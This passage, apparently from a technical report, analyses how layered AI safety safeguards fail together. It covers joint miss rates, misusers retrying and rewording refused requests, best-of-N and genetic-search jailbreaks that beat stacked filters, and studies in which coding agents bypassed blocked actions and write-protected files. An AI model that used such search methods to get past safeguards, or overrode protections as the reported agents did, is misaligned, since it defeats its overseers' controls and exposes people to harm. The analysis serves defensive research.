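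These results make a φ of 0.3 to 0.6 a more reasonable starting point than zero for a stack with several AI judges, even without an attacker. But the evidence is indirect for incidental requests from ordinary users, because people and AI models wrote the dangerous actions as test cases, and the actions were commands for an agent to carry out, not questions to a chatbot.

### Why independence remains unproven

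A φ near zero does not prove that two layers fail independently, because a small sample can hide a real correlation. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any association large enough to matter. The test used the odds ratio, which is 1 when two layers' misses are unrelated. Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2 before running the test.

None of the four pairs of rules and judges passed. Three had samples so small that they would have failed even with an odds ratio of exactly 1. The fourth had a 90% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.35. When escalations counted as misses, that pair passed on its own but failed after a correction for testing four pairs.

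That fourth interval fell outside the range only at the low end, where the layers would overlap less than independence predicts, so the data are slightly more reassuring for a developer worried only about extra overlap. For two of the four pairs, the interval stayed below 2 under both ways of counting, although these intervals are not corrected for multiple tests. The interval for the rules and the OpenAI judge reached 10 when escalations counted as caught, because that pair had only two joint misses.

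Yang also tried a looser standard, a φ between −0.3 and 0.3. All four pairs met it, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were plainly related, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had planned to check the standard against this pair and rejected the standard when the pair passed. The study therefore supports a low correlation between rules and judges on these actions, but it does not support using exactly zero in a safety estimate.

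### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap in the judges' misses comes from some actions being harder than others. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then compared the two judges' misses within groups of actions with similar scores. If difficulty explained all of the overlap, those misses would look independent within each group.

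Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the joint misses beyond what independence predicts, depending on the method:

| Layers used to score difficulty | Escalations count as caught | Escalations count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rule layer lowers the share because its misses are a poor guide to what judges find hard, which makes the difficulty score less accurate. Even without the rules, two judges can sort actions into only three groups, by whether neither, one or both missed them. Actions within a group can still differ in difficulty, and the overlap this causes is counted as unexplained.

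The score can also exaggerate difficulty. If similar training gives all four judges the same blind spot, the actions they miss will look inherently hard, even though a different kind of safeguard might catch them easily. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, too, difficulty depends on how developers build the versions. The correct share therefore depends on which layers an action has to be difficult for.

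Yang warns against treating the unexplained part as proof of a shared mechanism. Disguised commands fooled two judges together less often than other actions of similar difficulty, which counts against one possible mechanism, that disguise fools several judges at once. The test was weak, because no pair of judges had more than three joint misses on the most heavily disguised commands. An earlier study of safeguards under attack also could not separate difficulty from shared mechanisms.

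A developer who has measured the joint miss rate directly can use it without knowing why the layers fail together, but the cause affects what the developer should do next. Rules or a specialized classifier may catch many of the missed requests if only AI judges find them hard, but adding a different kind of safeguard will help little if the requests are hard for every kind.

### Errors become more alike as models improve

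AI judges' mistakes may overlap more as the judges become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity score that allows for accuracy. The score is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to exam-style questions, and every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. An output classifier built on the same model family as the chatbot might be lenient in the same way. However, these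 were tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they do not show how large the effect is for harmful requests.

Choosing a different vendor may not avoid the problem. Yang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when models from different vendors both get a question wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. Yang's results with the DeepSeek judge suggest the same.

Correlation can also rise because models stop making mistakes on easy requests. In the earlier example with 9,000 easy requests and 1,000 hard ones, if both layers stop missing the easy ones, each layer's miss rate falls from 5% to 3.2%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 1.06% to 1.02%, and φ rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The layers are no more alike on hard requests than before, but all their remaining misses are now on hard requests. A developer who applied the product rule to the new miss rates would expect a joint miss rate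 of 0.10%, about a tenth of the actual rate.

Yang observed this with the extra cloud rules that improved the rule layer but not the stack. On the collection that included cloud systems, the rule layer's correlation with every judge rose, in one case from 0.18 to 0.27, although the number of joint misses did not change.

### When a shared miss is a shared interpretation

For a borderline request, whether a layer has missed anything depends on who labels the request. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons why annotators disagree about what is safe: they may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. For example, a policy against "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote it in a lesson. AI models that label data also disagree with each other.

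Developers usually settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote, which gives a contested request a definite label. Suppose most annotators label the historian's wartime letter harmful because it describes explosives, but two layers let it through because their policies permit translating historical documents. The test records a joint miss, although both layers worked as their developers intended.

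A few such requests can create most of the measured correlation. Suppose 200 of 10,000 supposedly harmful requests are contested and both layers treat all of them as harmless. On the other 9,800, each layer independently misses 300, so both miss about 9. The measured miss rate is then 5% for each layer, the joint miss rate is 2.1% and φ is 0.39. If the developer instead decides that the 200 requests are acceptable, the joint miss rate falls to 0.09% and φ to zero, even though neither layer has changed.

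Layers trained on the same data can learn the same interpretation of a policy. Oesterling and colleagues built simple models that predict an annotator's labels from the concepts a text mentions, such as weapons or drugs, with more than 80% accuracy for AI annotators. Annotators' readings of a policy are therefore regular enough for a classifier to learn. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trained a small safety classifier on the training data of WildGuard, an older and much larger classifier. The two differ in size and design, but a developer who used both would have two layers trained on the same labelled examples.

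Contested labels probably do not explain most of the correlation in Yang's study. For the collection that included cloud systems, an independent annotator relabelled all 224 original cases without seeing the first labels, and the 31 cases where the labels disagreed were dropped. The judges' misses were still strongly correlated on the remaining cases, with a median φ of 0.53, although only 87 of those cases were dangerous. Dropping the disputed cases also removed the borderline ones, so the result is weak evidence about how layers overlap on requests like the historian's.

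One remedy is to label contested requests separately. Zaratiana and colleagues note that another classifier, Qwen3Guard, has a "controversial" category for requests whose status depends on the policy. A developer could label test requests this way and calculate the joint miss rate twice, once counting the controversial requests as harmful and once excluding them. The difference would show how much of the apparent overlap depends on interpretation.

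### Nineteen guardrails on the same requests

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on examples from eight domains, including finance, law and computer code. It paired harmful examples, generated from written safety rules, with harmless ones on the same topics to test whether classifiers could tell them apart. The classifiers let harmful content through more often than they blocked harmless content. If several layers share this tendency, borderline requests are likely to pass all of them.

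Kang and colleagues score each classifier separately, but their results by subject imply some overlap in what the classifiers miss. WildGuard missed 9.8% of harmful examples about European privacy law and 49.7% of those about code. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian also did much worse on code, missing 12.2% of the privacy law examples and 45.4% of the code examples.

Across the 12 subject areas that Kang and colleagues report, weighted equally, WildGuard's miss rate averaged 24.5% and Granite Guardian's averaged 18.0%. Multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 4.4%. If the classifiers were independent within every area, their joint miss rate would be higher, at 5.2%, because they tend to do badly in the same areas. The difference between the two joint rates is Littlewood and Miller's covariance, calculated from subject matter alone.

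Difficulty also varies within each area, so the real overlap may well be larger. Based on the separate scores alone, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 17.0%, which is the average across areas of the lower of the two classifiers' miss rates. A developer could narrow that range by running both classifiers on the public dataset and counting the harmful examples that both miss.

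## How retries and rephrasing by casual misusers change joint failure

A student who wants a forged doctor's note gets a refusal, rewords the request and sends it again. Each try gives the safeguards another chance to miss, so repeated asking is a weak form of search, even if the student learns almost nothing from each refusal. To estimate how many casual misusers succeed, a developer needs the probability that at least one try gets past every layer, which can be much higher than the joint miss rate for a single request.

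### A hundred tries at two layers

Suppose a misuser makes 100 tries against two layers that each miss 5%. If misses are independent both between the layers and from one try to the next, each try gets through with probability 0.25%. The chance that at least one of N tries gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^N

which is 22% for 100 tries. If the layers always miss together but each try is a fresh draw, 0.05 replaces 0.0025 and the result is 99.4%. If the request alone determines the outcome, a request that fails once will always fail, and retrying adds nothing.

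| How misses behave | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers independent, each try a fresh draw | 0.25% | 0.75% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Layers always miss together, each try a fresh draw | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| Layers independent, request fixes the outcome | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Layers always miss together, request fixes the outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

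Dependence between layers therefore helps misusers, because the layers tend to miss the same things, but dependence between tries helps developers, because a second try is likely to end like the first.

The table also shows that the worst-case limit of 5% applies only to a single try. For several tries, the developer has to calculate, for each layer, the share of people for whom it misses at least once. The lowest of these shares is the new limit. With fresh draws, it is 14.3% after three tries.

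A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, while an input classifier usually gives the same text the same score. Suppose the classifier always misses the same 5% of requests, and the model answers a random 5% of the time. A single try gets through both layers 0.25% of the time. Over 100 identical tries, the model will almost certainly answer at least once, so nearly every request that the classifier misses gets through, or 4.97% of all requests. The model's refusals then add almost no protection, even though the two layers' misses are unrelated.

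### How much depends on the request

In real stacks, retries are neither entirely fresh draws nor certain to repeat the first outcome. Let θ be the probability that one try at a particular request passes every layer. The share of requests still blocked after N tries is E[(1 − θ)^N], where the average is over all requests. This applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about uneven difficulty to repeated tries instead of separate layers.

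To calculate the average, we need to know how θ varies. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Its density is

θ^(a−1) · (1 − θ)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where the Beta function B(a, b) makes the total probability equal to 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N only changes the exponent b − 1 to b + N − 1, so integrating over θ gives

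share still blocked = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

When N is large, the share of requests still blocked after N tries is approximately proportional to N^(−a). With a = 1, ten times as many tries cut the blocked share by about 90%. With a = 0.1, they cut it by only about 20%, because many of the remaining requests have almost no chance of getting through.

The correlation between two tries at the same request is 1/(a + b + 1). If 1% of first tries get through, the share of requests that eventually do is:

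| Correlation between tries | a and b | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh draws) | – | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1 and 99 | 2.9% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 and 9.9 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 (fixed outcomes) | – | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A rough guess at the correlation is often good enough for three tries, but over 100 tries, even a correlation of 0.09 cuts the result to about a third of what it would be if the tries were independent.

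After i failed tries, the chance that the next one gets through is a/(a + b + i). In the row with a correlation of 0.09, this chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after ten failures and 0.09% after 100. It falls because the easier requests have already got through, not because the safeguards have improved.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this formula with three automated attacks on two models. They made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would get through within 1,000 tries. Their best method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It applies each request's observed success rate to further tries, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

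The formula also worked for numbers of tries closer to what a casual misuser might make. For one combination of attack and model, ten tries per request were enough to predict the success rate at 50 tries to within 0.25 points. However, Feng and colleagues tested models without other layers around them, and their values of a and b apply only to the requests and attacks they used. A developer would have to fit the formula to the whole stack, using requests worded like those of casual misusers.

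Ranking two systems by first tries alone can also put them in the wrong order. One attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after fifteen. Similarly, a stack with a lower joint miss rate on single requests may be weaker against people who keep trying.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that attack success keeps rising over thousands of automated variations of a request, roughly as a power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the relationship is not a clean power law because the exponent drifts with the number of tries. The disagreement matters most when extrapolating to thousands of tries, and casual misusers make far fewer than that.

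### What counts as getting through

Success rates for repeated requests depend heavily on how researchers score the replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, 100 times each without changing the wording. They counted a request as successful if at least one reply was:

| How they scored the replies | Successful requests |
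|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| AI evaluator that checks whether the reply is specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal reading by hand | about 42% |

Some of the replies without refusal phrases were incoherent, so the 100% does not mean the model gave harmful help with every request. But repetition had an effect, because none of the 50 requests succeeded on a single try under any of the three automated methods.

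Scoring errors also accumulate over many tries, so an error rate that is tolerable for single replies can be too high for a test of repeated ones. If an evaluator wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, at random, 63% of requests will appear to succeed within 100 tries even if the model never gives harmful help.

Even if the 50% figure were accurate, a developer could not tell from it how much the chance of success depends on the try and how much on the request. Every request might have a 0.7% chance on each try, or half the requests might have a much higher chance and the rest none. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs the number of successful replies for each request.

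### Resending, rewording and learning from refusals

A misuser can resend the same text, reword it naturally, or use the refusal message to decide what to change. Biroli treats chance in the wording separately from chance in the reply. If someone tries N wordings and sends each one M times, the share of requests still blocked is

E over requests of (E over wordings of (1 − p)^M)^N

where p is the chance that one reply to a particular wording gets through.

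For example, suppose that 10% of the ways to word a request get through half the time and the rest never do. A single try succeeds 5% of the time. Sending one wording ten times succeeds about 10% of the time, because repetition helps only if the wording is one that can get through. Sending ten unrelated wordings once each succeeds 40% of the time.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which wording mattered much more than the number of tries. An automated rewriter made eight attempts at each of 366 requests that a filter had blocked, alternating between two styles. The four attempts in one style got 138 requests past the filter, while the four in the other got only 16. The filter was only one layer, so other safeguards might still have caught the results.

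Rewording can also make several layers more likely to miss at once, as Karne's indirect wordings did. Those wordings raised the share of requests that the model answered from 1.9% to 53%. A casual misuser who happens to reword a refused request less directly might therefore be as likely to get an answer from the model as someone who made about 40 independent tries with the blunt version.

People with harmless requests see the same differences. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that models wrongly refused several creative prompts. Some worked when the testers repeated them, and others needed a clarification. Claude Fable 5 wrongly classified four prompts as cyber misuse and kept doing so over several attempts.

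Tries within one conversation may also affect each other. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) simulated users with suicidal thoughts who repeatedly declined a chatbot's suggestion to seek help but were not trying to defeat a safeguard. In 1,852 of 2,550 conversations (73%), the chatbot gave a reply without such a suggestion before the user had declined ten times. This figure alone does not prove that repetition made the chatbots more likely to leave out the suggestion, since a constant 12% chance of leaving it out in each reply would produce about the same result over ten replies.

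The Beta formula assumes that earlier failures do not change how someone chooses the next try. This is roughly true of someone who resends a request or rewords it on impulse, but not of someone who uses each result to improve the next attempt. A casual misuser who starts doing this can reasonably be called a determined attacker.

By that standard, a student who adds one detail requested in the refusal is still a casual misuser. Someone who compares refusals, keeps the most promising wordings and varies them has become a determined attacker, even after only five tries. Someone who uses a program to send thousands of variations has also become one, because the volume makes up for the lack of skill.

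### How often people try again

Most people do not try again in the same conversation after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public logs of conversations with AI models from 2023 to 2025. In the main analysis, the model refused the opening request in about 22,200 conversations, and the user sent another message in 3,046 of them, or 14%.

An AI judge sorted the 2,651 follow-up messages that contained text. In 58%, the user repeated or reworded the request, and in another 20%, escalated to jailbreak-style tactics. The rest mostly changed the subject or complained. About 7% of refusals therefore led to an ordinary retry and about 2% to a jailbreak attempt. Many of these jailbreak attempts may be copied, and those belong with the determined population.

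These figures miss people who retry in a new conversation. Kireyev found the same story prompt, word for word, in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. The figures also include people with harmless requests, and the logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how casual misusers behave on a commercial service.

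If 7% of people whose request fails try once more with the same chance of success, the share who get through rises only from 0.25% to about 0.27%. Retries add much more risk if a small group persists or if rewording greatly improves the odds. The logs record what people did immediately after a refusal, but not how many times they tried in total.

*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found popular prompts that a single user had run more than 100 times, possibly to see different pictures. A hundred tries is therefore realistic for some users, although these people were not trying to overcome a refusal.

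### Limits on the whole sequence of tries

Account checks become more useful when someone retries, because each blocked try leaves evidence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among prohibited uses, so repeated rewording may count against an account even if every try fails.

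According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a company that builds products on its models gets errors and a warning email if its requests repeatedly exceed a risk threshold. If those requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the company loses access. If the company labels each user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI can block that user alone. These user-level restrictions currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they would not stop the student who wants a doctor's note.

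A simple model shows what such a limit can achieve. Let q be the chance that a try gets through the other layers, and s the chance that a blocked try leads to a suspension. Someone who never gives up will get through before being suspended with probability

q / (q + s − q·s)

If s is 20%, suspension comes after five blocked tries on average. With fresh draws and a q of 5%, the misuser succeeds 21% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed if there were no limit. With a q of 0.25%, the misuser succeeds 1.2% of the time. Opening two more accounts raises the chance of success from 21% to 50% in the first case, which is why OpenAI tells companies to stop blocked users from signing up again.

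The value of s depends on how well the check recognizes repeated attempts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one monitor that read whole conversations flagged 12% of those with a successful jailbreak and 15% of the others, so its alarms did not help find the successful ones. These were deliberate attacks, and a casual misuser's near-identical requests may be easier to recognize.

Account checks can also act too late. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some users received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but a suspension only prevents further tries, and those users already had the guides.

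### Agents that retry on their own

When a safeguard blocks an AI agent's action, the agent may look for a way past it to finish the task, even if its user wants nothing harmful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents ordinary tasks on computers with security restrictions that the agents weren't told about. Some agents retried blocked actions, some looked for another route and some gave up. The restrictions caused extra failures, mostly because agents ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, not because they stopped early.

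How much an agent retries depends partly on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that when a search tool refused to return results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 increased its searches from 2.2 to 4.3 per question on one set of questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3.

Explicit instructions can stop some models from bypassing file protections, but not all. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue real coding sessions that required changing a write-protected file. All three sometimes bypassed the protection. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions.

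A developer who sorts requests by the user's intent would count these actions as incidental and assume no search took place. Sorting them by how they came about puts them closer to a casual misuser's retries, or to a determined attack if the agent learns from each block.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, limits this kind of retrying. A classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

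In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. If an agent made three equally dangerous attempts and the classifier's errors were independent, at least one attempt would get through 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

Handing control to the user may not add much protection. The testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, including 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, close to the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent. The testers added little protection mainly because they approved so many dangerous commands, not because their misses overlapped with the classifier's. People who have just seen the classifier block three actions in a row might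 be more careful, but the test did not cover that situation.

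## What determined attackers do to joint failure

A determined attacker keeps searching until a request gets past every layer. The rate at which all the layers fail together therefore depends on the attacker's search as well as on the layers. Long before language models had safeguards, security researchers disagreed about whether probabilities can describe an opponent who acts on purpose.

### Probabilities for deliberate attacks

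Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities can describe deliberate attacks, just as they describe software failures. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the input that triggers it, but engineers still describe the failures with a probability because they don't know which inputs will arrive or which bugs remain. Similarly, an attacker's intent explains how a break-in happens, but the defender still doesn't know when the next one will come or what form it will take.

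Littlewood and Strigini say the argument applies best to new attacks, because once someone has found a hole, others may use it intensively until the owner fixes it. They also accept that data will sometimes be missing. Vandalism by large crowds is common enough to forecast, but for a single attack by a hostile government, "statistical extrapolation will be close to impossible". A probability then expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) add that probabilities help people reason about uncertainty but do not remove it.

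### Layers that make up for each other's weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini see a role for what they call tailored diversity, in addition to keeping layers separate or building them with different methods. Tailored diversity makes each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They discuss it for intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer network.

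Tailoring requires a miss rate for each type of attack, because an average hides where each layer is weak. Suppose that a share w1 of attacks belongs to type 1, that layers A and B miss shares A1 and B1 of those attacks, and so on for the other types. Applying the worst-case limit to each type separately gives

joint ≤ w1 · min(A1, B1) + w2 · min(A2, B2) + …

For example, suppose layer A misses 2% of type 1 attacks and 50% of type 2 attacks, and layer B does the reverse. If the two types are equally common, each layer misses 26% overall, so the ordinary worst-case limit on joint failure is 26%. Calculating the limit separately for each type lowers it to 2%, and it stays at 2% even if attackers switch entirely to one type.

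This protection disappears if both layers are weak against the same type. Suppose 1% of the attacks in a test belong to a third type, and both layers miss half of them. The limit rises only slightly, to 2.5%. But attackers who discover the weakness can use that type every time, and for them the limit is 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they recommend measuring detectors separately on each type.

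### When the attacker chooses the requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed object that models of this kind, which come from research on accidental failures, assume a fixed distribution of requests, even if it is unknown. An attacker chooses the distribution and can change it after seeing what the layers have in common, which also changes any estimate of how the layers overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always reporting which attacker produced an estimate, and treating results from a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the layers are.

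Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, made a similar objection about terrorism. In their invented example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut those deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst using the standard method would assume that the attackers will choose B and defend only against B. But if the attackers can find out first whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

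The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Littlewood and Strigini's limit covers attackers who change the mix of known request types, but not attackers who search within one type. Such a search can find requests that a layer misses much more often than it missed the test requests, so the miss rates A1 and B1 change as well as the share w1. A probability of joint failure is still meaningful then, but only for a stated kind of attacker with a stated budget.

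### How search finds the joint misses

Suppose an attacker wants one particular harmful answer. Of all the ways to word the request, 1 in 100 gets past the stronger of two layers and half get past the weaker one, and the layers fail independently. A random wording passes both 0.5% of the time, half as often as it passes the stronger layer alone. But an attacker who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 99.3% chance of finding one that passes both. The weaker layer raises the average number of tries needed from 100 to 200 but hardly changes the outcome. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer tries.

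Against a persistent attacker, an extra layer may add work without preventing success. Gashi and colleagues measure security by the number of attempts an attacker needs. They studied a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels and found that giving each channel its own key can make an attack take much more work. But different keys do not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

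When attackers can search for a long time, whether any wording passes every layer matters more than how common such wordings are. For some harmful goals, no wording may get past the strongest layer. As the search grows, the share of goals that attackers achieve approaches the share for which at least one wording passes every layer. This can't exceed the share for which some wording passes the strongest layer. It will be close to that limit if the other layers only make suitable wordings rarer, and much lower if one layer catches exactly the wordings that another misses, which is what tailored diversity aims for.

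*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found this effect in research on image classifiers. It tested a combination of three separately designed detectors of manipulated images. An attacker had to alter an image hardly more to fool all three than to fool the strongest one.

He and colleagues also tested a defense designed to combine two complementary parts. It had been 99.74% accurate against attacks that didn't take the defense into account, but when attacks were designed to defeat it, it was not much stronger than the better of the two parts alone. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and its defenses, which is more than most attackers know about a commercial AI service.

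### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the same thing happens with language models. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that refuses relatively little:

- a guard model, which is a classifier that checks both the request and the reply
- a likelihood filter and a token-anomaly filter, which look for statistically unusual text
- two probes, which read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer
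- a refusal prompt, which primes the model to decline
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several altered copies of the request and follows the majority

The attacks pursued 100 harmful goals, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call behaviors. One attack was a genetic search that evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per behavior. The other used a language model as the attacker and evaluated 24. They attacked each safeguard separately and ran everything three times, which gives 300 attempts for each figure. The table shows how often a harmful answer got through:

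| Safeguard around Vicuna | Plain requests | Genetic search | Model-run attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Aggregator | 3% | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7% | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | 3% | 75% | 7% |

These rates count goals, not single requests. They also include the model's own refusals, so they describe the model and one safeguard together.

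Only the guard model made a large difference against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five let through about as much as the model did with no safeguard.

An automated grader labeled which answers were harmful, and it sometimes gave identical text different labels. One of the researchers relabeled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's labels. The new labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points for some safeguards but did not change the conclusions about how the safeguards overlap.

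The results may not apply to current commercial systems. The two models in the study, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023 and are far smaller than the models companies now offer. All the attacks used a single message instead of a conversation, and a real attacker could switch between many methods.

Alotaibi and Ahmed split the question of whether safeguards fail together into three: whether the same behaviors are vulnerable, whether the safeguards miss the same prompts, and how much gets through when all of them run together.

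### Whether the same behaviors are vulnerable

When the genetic search attacked each safeguard separately, it tended to succeed on the same behaviors. For the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on the model without safeguards. The average φ between two such runs was 0.620, so most of the overlap appears even when there are no safeguards to share a weakness. The two probes, the pair with the most overlap, exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty, since the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

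Therefore, no pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than two runs of the same attack did. This means the experiment does not show that any of the overlap comes from similarity in how the safeguards work. The safeguards are still not independent, because a φ of about 0.6 is far from zero.

Much of the overlap comes from difficulty, which also correlates layers' misses when nobody is attacking. Here, difficulty means how hard it is to get a harmful answer from the model without safeguards. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behavior succeeded against the model without safeguards, the average φ on Vicuna fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% drop. On Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, it fell from 0.285 to 0.187, a 34% drop. With the model-run attack on Vicuna, the drop was 48%. A developer therefore can't assume that the share due to difficulty in one system holds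 for another.

On Llama 2, the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. The instability became clear only with the third run. After two runs, no pair had appeared to exceed the baseline, which matched the result on Vicuna.

The guard model was the strongest safeguard, but its overlap with the others is the hardest to assess because only nine of 300 attempts got past it. Pairs that included it had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values don't show that the safeguards fail almost independently, because φ cannot exceed about 0.11 when one safeguard lets through 3% of attempts and the other 72%. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, which means every behavior that got past the guard also got past the filter.

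### Whether safeguards miss the same prompts

In a deployed stack, every layer receives the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and ran all 800 prompts through every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so the user received the model's own answer in both cases. This is why the two had a φ of 1.000, which would normally mean that they always fail together. Their correlation with having no safeguard was also 1.000. Four of the seven safeguards were nearly indistinguishable from no safeguard, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

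A high φ can mean that two layers share a weakness or that neither has any effect. A developer can tell which by running the same prompts through the model with no safeguards and comparing the results.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks does not measure how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but outcomes with the probe and with no safeguard still had a φ of 0.965, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but had a φ of 0.520, because it stopped many that would have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this comparison in only one of their three runs, so these figures are less certain than the others.

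### What gets through the assembled stack

A developer ultimately needs to know how much an attacker can get past all the layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed aimed the genetic search at whole stacks and compared the results with a prediction from the separate tests, the share of behaviors on which the search had beaten every member:

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best member alone |
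|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six let through 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for its best member. Based on the separate tests, it should have let through 47.3%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement.

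Multiplying the six miss rates would have been far more misleading, since it gives about 14%. The measured rate is about 85% of the way from that figure to the worst case. Part of the error comes from counting the model's own refusals six times, because every safeguard's rate includes them. A developer who tests each safeguard around a working model and then multiplies the results will make the same mistake.

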